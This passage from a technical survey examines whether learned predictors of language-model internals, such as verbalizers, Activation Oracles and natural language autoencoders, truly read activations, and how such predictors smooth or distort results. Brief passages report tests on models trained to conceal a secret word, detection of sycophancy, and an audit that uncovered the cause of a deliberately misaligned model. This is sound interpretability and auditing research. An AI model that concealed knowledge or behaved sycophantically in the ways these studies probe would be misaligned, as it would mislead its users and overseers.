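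Their alternatives, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, favour features that keep the predicted probabilities close to those for the full input. A standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives

$$0.55\ln\frac{0.55}{0.80}+0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.20}=0.16$$

for the summary without "denies", and zero for a selection that preserves the 55%. The word therefore counts as important although it lowers the chance of readmission. A researcher who uses ordinary Shapley values can reduce the problem by also reporting the features with large negative values.

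### Answering from the text

Other predictors, called verbalizers, answer questions about activations in words, much like the explainers that describe a sparse autoencoder's features. A verbalizer is usually a copy of the target model, often with extra training. Its answers are useful mainly when they contain something the researcher couldn't learn from the text that produced the activations.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two methods on tasks from earlier research, such as naming a country's currency. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a copy of the target model with no further training. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the copy to answer questions about activations and gives it the activations of every token. For comparison, they gave the same underlying model the original text and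 the question, without activations. Across six tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, the text alone and LIT both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B, the text alone scored 68% and LIT scored 61%.

They then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the target's activations. An ordinary Llama that saw only these imperfect reconstructions also averaged 64%. A verbalizer could therefore pass these tests by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

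### Answering from the verbalizer's own knowledge

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues created PersonaQA to separate the two models' knowledge. It contains fictional biographies with attributes such as a home country and a favourite food. They taught these facts to the target but not to the verbalizer, then gave the verbalizer the target's activations from prompts about the fictional people. LIT averaged 33% over six attributes when the attributes fitted common associations with the names. It averaged about 4% when the attributes were shuffled among the people, and scored zero when both names and attributes were invented. On the shuffled version, the verbalizer's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, as one would expect if it was guessing from the names.

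In another experiment, only the verbalizer learned the invented facts. A verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge would have scored zero, but LIT scored 12% to 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes scored 24% to 50%. Lucky guesses probably account for some of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes gets credit if any of its many outputs contains the answer. Even so, the verbalizer could have learned the list of possible answers only from its own training.

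These results are strong evidence that common tests can't distinguish a verbalizer that reads activations from one that answers without them. The experiments covered only two methods and models of about 8 billion parameters, so they don't rule out that verbalizers can sometimes read a target model's knowledge.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used a wider range of training tasks. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the target model, fine-tuned on about a million examples. These include questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no classification questions, and requests for the words before or after the tokens whose activations the oracle receives.

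They then applied the oracles to fine-tuned versions of the target that had learned new facts. These facts appeared in neither the prompts nor the oracles' training data. In the Taboo test, each fine-tuned model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on a model's internals. On a shuffled version of PersonaQA, oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, while untrained copies were right about 5% of the time. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

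Guessing is unlikely to explain the PersonaQA results, because many attribute values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so a random guess would be right about 3% to 5% of the time. At least some of the facts must have come from the activations. But the fine-tuned models could answer over 80% of open-ended questions about these people, so the open-model oracles recovered only a small part of that knowledge.

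The oracles were often wrong and were not trained to express uncertainty. Anthropic, which took part in the research, warns that an oracle may also make inferences that the target has not made. For example, the target may represent several facts about a user without representing that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict nationality could infer this from those facts and wrongly attribute the inference to the target.

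*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 report that the method gave vague answers, invented details and had near-chance accuracy at detecting sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user. Bauer and colleagues, who include Karvonen, found that some of the poor results came from the scoring. Oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" whatever the question. On one sycophancy task, scoring these answers directly gave an accuracy of 0.50, but scoring the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83.

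They also found that sampling several answers helps identify guesses. On Taboo, 46.6% of single answers were correct. When they kept only the items where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of the items remained. Agreement doesn't help when an oracle reports its own knowledge, because the oracle may give the same wrong answer every time.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

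Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, restricted what the verbalizer receives. An encoder reduces each activation of Llama-3.1-8B to 16 active concepts from a list of 32,768. A decoder, a copy of Llama with some extra trainable weights, then answers questions using only those concepts. Huang and colleagues first trained the two parts together to predict the text that follows, then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions.

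Joint training creates the same risk as in L2X, because the concepts could become a code that only the decoder can use. But the encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to signal that question's answer. Researchers can also check what each concept responds to by looking at the texts that activate it.

The best evidence that the decoder reads activations comes from an experiment with 58 concepts, such as denim. Huang and colleagues added a vector for each concept to Llama's activations for the message "Hi." and asked the decoder what the model was thinking about. Although the concept did not appear in the text, the decoder named it much more often than Llama itself or a similar verbalizer without a bottleneck. In another test, the prompt contained a secret hint with the answer to a question about prime numbers. The decoder revealed that Llama had used the hint more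 often than Llama did when asked directly, but the decoder could have inferred this from traces of the prompt's text.

The active concepts can also help check surprising answers. Llama usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request, but the decoder mentioned legal liability in about half of cases. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts concerned legal or formal contexts. This is weak support, because the same concept also responds to full stops and references to future events. There is better support for the decoder's answers about why Llama mistakenly judges 9.11 to be greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were active in over 90% of cases. In an earlier experiment by a team with some of the same researchers, suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error.

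### Natural Language Autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a verbalizer, which describes an activation in words, and a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Both learn to reduce the reconstruction error. Apart from an initial stage on summaries written by Claude, the verbalizer was trained without questions or labelled answers. In their tests, the descriptions preserved enough information to explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

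As with L2X, the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order.

A false description can still pass this test. If the verbalizer always described activations about tax law as being about sailing, the reconstructor could learn the connection, and a French translation would still mention sailing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that accurate reconstruction shows that a description is enough to identify an activation, but not that it is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports supporting evidence from an earlier system. The system's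 descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contained false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. Claims about general themes were more accurate than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the resulting descriptions. In one example from their own Qwen autoencoder, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but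 the description gave it as Kristopher Ellis. A true statement about the model's internal state would count as unsupported if the text didn't mention it, so these figures are not error rates for claims about the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description could change the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 normally completes a rhyme about a carrot with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the description had captured something that influenced the model's choice of word.

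In an audit of a deliberately misaligned model, an AI agent using the autoencoder could discover the cause of the misalignment without access to the training data. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the audited model, so information about the cause may already have been in its own weights. That information is useful to an auditor wherever it comes from. Starting the verbalizer from a copy made before the misalignment training would show whether the activations alone were enough. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this test by applying autoencoders to the differences between the activations of Taboo models and those of the original models. This recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

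Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an autoencoder's descriptions can help even when the information is in the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate from the descriptions than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger reader might not need the descriptions. Briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague.

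### Testing where the answers come from

Four tests can help to separate what a predictor reads in the target from what it gets elsewhere:

| Test | Result suggesting that the predictor reads the target | Result suggesting another source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the activations | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same |
| Swap in another model's activations | Answers change to match the other model | Answers stay the same |
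| Randomise the target's weights and retrain the predictor | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same |
| Train the predictor on random labels | It learns them poorly | It learns them well |

To test whether the activations help, a predictor should be compared with a model that had the same training but received the input text in place of the activations. Without the same training, the comparison model might score lower only because it had less practice with the questions. For the explainers trained on patching outcomes, leaving out the replacement activation made little difference. A fair test also requires giving the predictor enough activations. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to change its line of reasoning, its average score was 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The higher score was better than Qwen's own score from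 the full text.

Bazzani and Mossing cite a less favourable result, in which several activation-based methods, including Natural Language Autoencoders, were no better than a transcript-only baseline at predicting whether changing a prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

**One test is to swap in another model's activations.** A researcher could teach one copy of the target model that Maria's favourite food is pizza and another copy that it is sushi, then run both on the same prompt. A verbalizer that reads the activations should change its answer from pizza to sushi. If it outputs "pizza" both times, it is probably guessing or using its own knowledge. The two copies should differ only in these facts, because a verbalizer may fail on an unrelated model whose activations have a different format.

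Swapping activations between inputs is an easier but weaker test. Lek and colleagues compared each description with one from a very similar text that had a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After a few hundred training steps, the right description made the correct answer about 3 to 11 times as probable as the wrong description did. The descriptions therefore contain details of the particular input, but those details could still come from its text. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar check, which keeps the list of candidate concepts fixed and tests whether their ranking changes with the activation.

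One control is to **randomise the target's weights** and retrain the predictor. A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still carry information about the input. If a predictor reaches 85% on the trained target and 70% on the randomised one, at most 15 points depend on what the target learned. The predictor must be retrained because it would probably fail on unfamiliar activations whatever it normally relies on. For patching effects, the researcher must also measure new labels, since different weights produce different effects. Jethani and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Julius Adebayo and others in which some explanations looked acceptable even when the network's weights were random.

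John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a fixed random label, so that "dog" might always have label 7, and trained probes to predict the labels from activations. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which label belongs to which word. Hewitt and Liang subtract the accuracy on random labels from the accuracy on the real task and call the difference selectivity. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points. A simpler probe with scores of 96% and 70% would have a selectivity of 26 points, so its accuracy would be better evidence about the activations.

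A control task measures how well a predictor can memorise, so it doesn't detect facts that a verbalizer learned before the experiment. A swap test is better for detecting them. To test a predictor of patching effects, the researcher can fine-tune the target model until different attention heads matter, measure the new effects on a few prompts, and check whether the predictions change in the same way.

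## Smoothing, false correlations and lost differences

A predictor that reads a network's activations can score well on new items and still misrepresent how the results vary. Researchers usually plot the predictions by layer, sort them, group them into clusters or correlate them with some other property. Small errors on individual items can distort all of these analyses, because similar items often have similar errors.

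### Predictions vary less than measurements

Suppose an attention head has an effect of 4 on half of all prompts and no effect on the rest, and the predictor's inputs don't show which kind a prompt is. Training on squared error pushes the predictor toward the average, 2, for every prompt, even though the effect is never 2. The predictions then make the head look as if it has a steady, moderate effect.

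In general, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average true value among all items with the same inputs $x$. The variance of the true values $r$ has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[r\mid x]\bigr)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(r\mid x)\bigr].$$

The variance of the true values has two parts. The first is the variance of the average values for each set of inputs, and the second is the variance among items with the same inputs. An ideal predictor returns the average for each set of inputs, so its predictions lack the second part. The share of variance it keeps is the square of its correlation with the true values. With a correlation of 0.8, it keeps 64% of the variance, and the standard deviation of its predictions is 0.8 times that of the true values.

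Smoothing affects extreme values most. If the values follow a bell curve, 2.3% of them are more than two standard deviations above the mean. The predictions are less spread out, so the same threshold is $2/0.8=2.5$ of their standard deviations above the mean, and only 0.6% of them exceed it. Of 10,000 components, about 228 have an effect that large, but the predictions exceed the threshold for only about 62, even though their average is exactly right.

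Dividing the predictions by 0.8 restores the variance and the number of components above the threshold. But it can't restore the missing information, and only about 43% of the components with truly large effects would exceed the threshold. The average squared error also rises slightly, from 0.36 to 0.40 of the true variance.

Covert and colleagues' predictors of Banzhaf values and LIME showed an extreme form of this shrinkage, since they returned almost zero for most images.

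### Blurred weather forecasts

Weather forecasting has produced some of the most detailed evidence on smoothing. Neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather now compete with physics simulations and run far faster. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) examined one of them, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather's average errors were slightly lower than those of the physics model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts from the third to the tenth day of the forecast.

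Pangu-Weather's forecasts had too little variation at distances below about 500 to 700 km, although its grid points are less than 30 km apart. Its vertical air movements were about 40% weaker than those in a physics model with the same nominal resolution. Five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather forecast a pressure of 986 hectopascals at the centre of Typhoon Doksuri, where lower pressure means a stronger storm. The physics model forecast 957, and the actual pressure was 944.

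Blurring a forecast can improve its score. A forecast that puts a storm 200 km from its true position is penalized twice, for showing a storm where there is none and for missing the real one. Forecasting a weak, spread-out storm reduces the penalty.

Averaging doesn't fully explain the blur, though. Bonavita compared Pangu-Weather with the average of many physics forecasts that started from slightly different conditions. On the first day, this average still had nearly all the fine detail, while Pangu-Weather had lost much of it. By the fifth day, the average had lost more of the large-scale variation than Pangu-Weather had.

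Newer models have corrected much of the blur. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four models that generate a range of possible forecasts. The three without a physics component (FourCastNet 3, GenCast and AIFS-ENS) had realistic amounts of wind energy at each scale but did not reproduce the expected transfer of energy from small scales to large ones. As with the rescaled predictions, the right amount of variation didn't guarantee that the variation was in the right place. The test covered five days from a single starting date.

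### Missing reactions to small changes

In a physics model, a tiny change to the starting weather grows very quickly in storms, then spreads to affect the whole globe after about two weeks. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) found that Pangu-Weather completely missed the rapid early growth. When the changes were as large as the usual uncertainty about the starting weather, it broadly agreed with physics models.

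They later repeated the test on six AI models, including version 2 of FourCastNet, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). The starting conditions differed by only 0.1% of the usual uncertainty. In the most detailed physics simulation, the variance between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Some AI models showed no rapid growth. In others, the rapid growth came from numerical noise and had no connection with rainfall. It disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM when they ran on a different type of processor. After about 48 hours, differences grew at a similar rate in all the models.

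Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, which generates a range of forecasts. At a scale of about 400 km, its forecasts began with less than a tenth of the variance in the physics forecasts and never reached the same level. The other three models started near the expected level, so the experiment was a weaker test of their early growth in variance.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that the training data explained the missing rapid growth better than squared error did. They trained 12 networks with the same architecture and squared-error loss on a simplified weather system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that received only the slow variables missed the rapid growth. A network trained on all the variables at every time step showed growth much like the real system's, but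 its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

They found a similar trade-off in four published versions of Pangu-Weather. Shortening the forecast step from 24 hours to one hour made small differences grow faster, but cut the useful forecast range from 9.3 days to 2.0 days. The one-hour version also created too much variation at the smallest scales, so the faster growth was not entirely realistic.

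A predictor can thus be more accurate on the quantity researchers score because its training data leave out details that make the real system sensitive. The same could happen in interpretability if a researcher trains a predictor on effects averaged over many prompts or blocks of layers. Changing the loss function would not restore the differences that averaging removed.

### Gradients and importance scores

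Accurate values don't guarantee accurate slopes. If the true function is $x$ and the predictor returns $x+0.01\sin(100x)$, the prediction is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between 0 and 2, while the true slope is always 1. A researcher who uses the predictor's gradient to find influential inputs could mistake these ripples for properties of the network. A smoother predictor can instead miss real ripples.

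Engineers have studied a related problem with importance scores that cover an input's whole range. The Sobol index of input $i$ is the share of the output's variance that this input explains on its own:

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f\mid x_i]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

Calculating a sensitivity index directly takes many simulation runs, so engineers often use an emulator. Janon, Nodet and Prieur (2011), in *Certified metamodels for sensitivity indices estimation*, distinguish the sampling error in the result from the error caused by the emulator. Drawing more samples from the emulator reduces only the sampling error, so a researcher who draws a million samples from a fast emulator can get a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong value.

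In *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (Panin, 2019), there is a simple limit on the second error. If the inputs are independent and the emulator explains a share $R^2$ of the simulation's variance, then

$$|S_i-\hat S_i|\le\sqrt{1-R^2}.$$

The index can be wrong by up to 0.1 when the emulator explains 99% of the variance. When it explains 64%, the error can be as large as 0.6, so the bound rules out very little. Actual errors may be much smaller, but Panin proved that no general bound based on $R^2$ alone can be tighter.

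Even an error of 0.1 in the indices can reverse a ranking. Suppose the true function is $0.67x_1+0.74x_2$, the emulator has learned $0.74x_1+0.67x_2$, and the inputs are independent with a variance of 1. The emulator explains 99% of the variance. The true indices are 0.45 for $x_1$ and 0.55 for $x_2$, but the emulator gives 0.55 and 0.45, so it wrongly ranks $x_1$ first.

If an input has no influence, its true index is 0 and the estimate can't exceed $1-R^2$, or 0.01 in this example. A good emulator is therefore more reliable for ruling out inputs than for ranking those of similar importance.

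Interactions are harder to recover than single effects. The interaction between two components is the effect of changing both minus the effects of changing each alone, which takes four predictions to calculate. If each prediction has an independent error of 0.1, the interaction has an error of 0.2, and the interaction is often small. A predictor that only adds up single effects will always give an interaction of zero. In Erramilli's GPT-2 experiment, such a predictor would have missed more than half of the drop after both groups of heads were removed.

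### Correlations created by the predictor

Suppose a component's true effect $t$ has nothing to do with how common a token is, but the predictor relies partly on token frequency $f$:

$$p=0.6\,t+0.3\,f+e.$$

Suppose a model's predictions equal $0.6t+0.3f+e$, where the true effect $t$ and the frequency $f$ are independent with variance 1, and the independent noise $e$ has a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of the predictions is $0.36+0.09+0.25=0.70$. Their correlation with the true effects is $0.6/\sqrt{0.70}=0.72$, which many researchers would consider good. But they also have a correlation of $0.3/\sqrt{0.70}=0.36$ with frequency, when the true correlation is zero. With 1,000 predictions, this false correlation would be about 11 standard errors from zero, and making more predictions would make it look more certain.

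One possible cause is a training sample in which common tokens happened to have larger effects. Another is an input, such as activation size, that varies with both the effect and the token's frequency, so the predictor can't separate the two.

The problem is visible in the residuals (measured effect minus prediction), which in this example have a correlation of −0.42 with frequency. An audit of 100 items would probably detect this if the researcher thinks to check frequency.

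Even an ideal squared-error predictor can exaggerate a real pattern. Suppose the layer explains 20% of the variance in the true effects, and a predictor that receives the layer as an input explains 40% in total. Its predictions contain all of the variance between layers but only a quarter of the variance within them, so the layer accounts for half of the variance in the predictions. The average for each layer is correct, but the components within a layer look much more alike than they are.

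### Evidence from satellite predictions

Economists often use satellite images to predict income or forest cover, then use the predictions in a regression. Proctor, Carleton and colleagues (2025) found in *What Can Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning Measure?* that, on average, such predictions capture about half of the variation in ground measurements, which is a correlation of roughly 0.7, similar to the one in the token example.

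Proctor, Carleton and Sum (2026), in *Parameter recovery using remotely sensed variables*, measured what happens to the regressions. They write a prediction as $p=\theta+\lambda t+u$, where $\theta$ is a constant, $\lambda$ measures shrinkage and $u$ is the remaining error. If the true slope between $t$ and another variable $z$ is $\beta$, a regression of the predictions on $z$ gives, on average,

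$$\lambda\beta+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z,u)}{\operatorname{Var}(z)}.$$

The first term shrinks the true slope, and the second adds a false one. In the token example, the true slope $\beta$ is 0 and the covariance is 0.3, so the regression gives a slope of 0.3.

They illustrate the second term with roads and forests. If the training images include few rural roads in dense forest, the predictor may learn that land near roads has little forest. It will then underestimate forest cover near all roads, and a regression that uses its predictions will exaggerate the damage roads do to forests.

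Their main experiment used 40,000 one-kilometre squares across the United States, with both ground measurements and satellite predictions of six variables, including income, population density and forest cover. They also added temperature and rainfall. For 40 pairs of variables, they ran a regression with ground measurements and repeated it with satellite predictions in place of one of the two:

| Result | Prediction used as the explanatory variable | Prediction used as the outcome |
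|---|---|---|
| Median error in the slope | 23% | 10% |
| Mean error in the slope | 69% | 37% |
| 95% intervals containing the slope from ground measurements | Under 25% | Under 25% |

All six satellite variables were shrunken, with $\lambda$ ranging from 0.47 for income to 0.9 for forest cover. Shrinkage and random noise alone explained very little of the difference in error between pairs, but adding errors linked to the other variable in the pair explained nearly all of it.

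The slope still had the correct sign 99% of the time. However, the analysis included only pairs with a statistically significant relationship in the ground measurements, so it doesn't show how often satellite predictions produce a relationship where none exists. The samples were also large, which made the intervals so narrow that even moderate errors were enough to exclude the correct slope. Ground measurements for a small part of the sample can correct much of the error.

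### Differences that disappear

A real difference between groups can vanish from the predictions if the predictor's inputs don't identify the group. Suppose a researcher measures the effect of patching one attention head in a language model and in a fine-tuned copy, then trains one predictor on the combined results with only the prompt text as input. The average effect is 0.4 in the original and 1.0 in the copy. Since both models receive the same prompts, the predictor returns an average of 0.7 for each. If the researcher compared these predictions, they would conclude that fine-tuning had not changed the head's effect.

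Inputs that only partly identify the model still make the predicted difference too small. If the predictor can identify the right model 80% of the time, its best prediction is 0.88 when the inputs indicate the copy and 0.52 when they indicate the original. Averaged over each model's prompts, the predictions are 0.81 for the copy and 0.59 for the original. The predicted difference is therefore 0.22, while the true difference is 0.60.

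The overall average is right in both cases, so testing the average error would not reveal the problem. The loss would appear in the average residual for each group, which in the first case is −0.3 for the original model and +0.3 for the copy.

### Why the highest predictions are too high

Researchers often use a predictor to find the components with the largest effects. The components with the highest predictions tend to have large true effects, but they also tend to have positive prediction errors. If 1,000 components all have zero effect and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest prediction will typically be about 0.32.

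An ideal squared-error predictor would avoid this, because items with a prediction of 2 would have an average true value of 2. Real predictors have additional errors from limited training data, and rescaled predictions are also too extreme. In the token example, if all the quantities are normally distributed, the top 1% of predictions average 2.23, while the true effects of those items average 1.91. Their token frequency is also almost one standard deviation above the mean. A researcher who looked for what the items predicted to be most important had in common would therefore find high token frequency, which is unrelated to importance.

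As with attribution patching, fully measuring the selected items corrects their values but doesn't find important items that were ranked too low. The problem isn't always large. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested units with the highest and lowest machine scores, new participants' average ratings were close to the predictions.

### Which interpretability results are at risk

Some of these distortions have appeared in interpretability experiments, while others are inferences from arithmetic or from other fields:

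| Use of the predictions | Possible distortion | Basis for the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Map of effects by layer | Components in a layer look too similar | Inferred from arithmetic, though location explained much of the accuracy of Li and colleagues' patching explainer |
| Clusters of components | Clusters reflect the predictor's inputs | Inferred from arithmetic |
| Correlation with another property | The predictor creates or exaggerates the link | Shown for a verbalizer that guessed facts about people from their names; size of the error in regressions inferred from satellite studies |
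| Comparison of groups or methods | Real differences shrink, or differences in the predictor's accuracy look real | Shrinkage inferred from arithmetic; *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* found large differences in accuracy between definitions |
| Gradients of the predictor | Slopes are wrong although the values are accurate | Inferred from arithmetic and weather models |
| Interactions | Joint effects disappear | Shown by Erramilli for equations that only add effects |
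| List of the largest effects | Some values are too high and some components are missing | Poor ranking shown by Covert and colleagues for Banzhaf values and LIME; overstatement inferred from arithmetic |

Clusters need particular care because a clustering algorithm can produce convincing groups from very little information. In the example where the layer's share of the variance rose from 20% to 50%, an algorithm could sort components mainly by layer. These clusters might look like functional groups but mostly reflect an input the researcher supplied.

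The most direct check is to calculate the same map, correlation or list from actual measurements alone. If the 300-item audit from the earlier example covers 12 layers evenly, each layer has 25 measurements, and its average has a standard error of one-fifth of the standard deviation within the layer. That is precise enough to confirm large differences between layers, but not the fine structure of a map based on 100,000 predictions.

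## Using a few full-cost measurements to correct predictions

Full-cost measurements can reduce a predictor's errors as well as reveal them. The simplest repair is to replace a prediction with a measurement of the same item, but this improves only the measured items. The same number of measurements reduces error more if the researcher chooses items where the predictor is probably wrong, or uses the errors on measured items to correct predictions for similar unmeasured ones.

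### Finding the poor predictions

In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) trained predictors of Shapley values and tested two ways to find the poor predictions without measuring the true values.

One was disagreement between predictors. They trained the same kind of predictor 20 times with different random seeds, calculated the variance of the 20 predictions for each feature, and averaged it over the features. If three of the predictors give a word values of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, for example, at least two of them are wrong. This method takes 20 times as much training and can't reveal errors that all the predictors share, such as those they learned from biased labels.

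The other was a small second network, which they trained to predict the first one's error from the input. Its target for each training item was the squared difference between the first network's prediction and a sampled Shapley estimate. This difference includes the noise in the estimate, so the second network may flag items with noisy estimates as well as items with poor predictions. They trained it on the same items as the first network, whose errors are probably smaller on those items than on new ones. A researcher with enough labels could train it on a separate set.

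They tested both methods on four datasets, with 1,000 test items from each. Adult and News are tables, Yelp contains reviews, and Toxigen contains toxic and harmless statements. In each case they kept the half of the predictions with the lowest estimated error. The last column of the table follows from the other two:

| Dataset | Mean squared error, all items | Retained half | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
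| Adult | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

On Adult and Toxigen, the error in the other half was about eight times that in the retained half. On News it was only 1.6 times as large, so the method separated good predictions from poor ones much less clearly. For both text datasets, selecting items with the error-predicting network worked almost as well as sorting them by their true error.

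The reference values for text came from KernelSHAP with about 8,000 groups per item. Yang and colleagues found that two such runs on the same Yelp review had a rank correlation of only 0.63, so some of the measured error on Yelp is probably noise in the reference. The items with the lowest squared error didn't always have the most accurate rankings, so a researcher who needs rankings should train the second network to predict ranking error instead of squared error.

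### Blending a prediction with a noisy estimate

For the flagged items, the researcher can run a short sampling estimate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues combined it with the prediction instead of discarding the prediction:

$$\hat\phi=\lambda\,p+(1-\lambda)\,m,$$

where $p$ is the prediction, $m$ is the sampled estimate and $\lambda$ is the weight on the prediction. Suppose the prediction has a squared error of 0.04 and the sampled estimate one of 0.06, and the two errors are independent. Replacing the prediction would raise the error to 0.06. A blend with $\lambda=0.6$ has an error of $0.6^2\times0.04+0.4^2\times0.06=0.024$, which is lower than either.

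To choose $\lambda$, they grouped held-back items by estimated error. For each group, they found the weight that brought the blends closest to a second sampled estimate $m'$:

$$\lambda=\frac{\sum\,(m-m')\cdot(m-p)}{\sum\,\lVert m-p\rVert^2}.$$

The second estimate, $m'$, needs its own random draws, because comparing the blend with $m$ itself would always select $\lambda=0$. If $m'$ is unbiased, its noise adds the same expected amount to the error of every blend, so even a noisy $m'$ gives roughly the right weight.

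On Adult and Yelp, the sampled estimates were more accurate than the predictions, and blends of the two were more accurate still. On News and Toxigen, the sampled estimates were less accurate than the predictions, so replacing the flagged predictions with them raised the error, while blending the two lowered it. Blending 20% of the Yelp explanations raised the rank correlation with the reference from 0.2 to over 0.3.

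If a sampled estimate takes 100 runs of the model and the researcher blends 20% of the items, the average item takes 21 runs, including one for the prediction. But the blend keeps part of the predictor's bias, 60% of it when $\lambda=0.6$.

### Sampling only the remaining error

A Shapley value is an average over groups of features, so a researcher can also estimate a prediction's error by sampling groups. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, do this for one input at a time. They score some random groups with the model and fit a simple function $f$, either linear or made of decision trees, to those scores. They can calculate the Shapley values of $f$ exactly. Because Shapley values add,

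$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f),$$

and only the second term needs sampling. Its noise depends on how far $f$ is from the true scores. If the scores are around 10 and $f$ is never wrong by more than 0.5, the sampling error is at most about a twentieth of what it would be without $f$.

The correction must be calculated from groups that $f$ was not fitted to, because $f$ is unusually accurate on the ones it was fitted to. For Shapley values and a linear $f$, reusing those groups would make the correction zero. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the groups into parts, fit $f$ on all but one part, calculate the correction from the part left out, repeat this for each part, and average the results, which makes the estimate unbiased. Across eight datasets, the error was up to 3.4 times lower than that of the best earlier method. With few samples, though, the decision-tree version was worse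 than KernelSHAP.

The same correction would work with a shared predictor. The predicted values for an input define an additive function whose Shapley values are exactly those predictions. If the predictor was trained without that input, the researcher can use every sampled group for the correction.

### Correcting attribution patching

Patching a component on one pair of prompts involves no random draws, so a researcher who has run the patch has no reason to blend the result with an estimate. But the patch also reveals how wrong the attribution patching estimate was, and other components may have similar errors. Zhang and colleagues use these errors in a method called GUIDED-AP. Unlike the untrained corrections that Zhang and Wang and others developed, it learns from exact patches. For the neurons in one layer on one prompt, it works as follows:

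1. Calculate the attribution patching estimate for every neuron.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and choose eight neurons at random from each. These 64 neurons are the pilot sample.
3. Patch the pilot neurons and calculate their residuals.
4. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest estimates outside the pilot.
5. Use the exact effects for all 256 measured neurons, and add the pilot's median residual to every other estimate.

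Suppose the pilot's median residual is −0.02. For five neurons outside the sample, the results might be:

| Estimate | True effect | Residual | Corrected estimate | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0 |
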